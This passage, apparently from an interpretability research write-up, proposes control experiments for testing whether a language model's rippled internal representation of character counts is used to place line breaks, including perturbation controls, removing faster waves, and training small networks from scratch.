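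The test needs three controls. Replacing each vector's fitted part with itself should change nothing, which checks the procedure. Replacing the real average with the fitted one measures the damage from an imperfect fit. Making an equally large change in directions unrelated to the count, but with similar natural variation, shows whether any disturbance of that size moves the break. The conflict should also be small. Haiku's internal estimate is already off by about five characters, so a conflict of that size is less likely to create a vector unlike any the model normally produces.

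Another test is to remove the faster waves and lengthen the slowest one to compensate. In the three-wave example, this roughly halves the distance between neighbouring counts, so the same noise would cause about twice the error. If the model uses ripples for precision, its line breaks should get less accurate without moving earlier or later on average. If neither this test nor the conflict has an effect, the vectors contain ripples that the model does not use to place line breaks.

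A positive result would still not show that ripples are the best design, because the later layers were trained with a rippled curve and might fail with any other. Testing that would require training small networks from scratch, giving them all the same number of dimensions for the count and penalizing the faster waves in half of them. If the networks without ripples place line breaks just as accurately, the capacity argument does not explain why ripples form.
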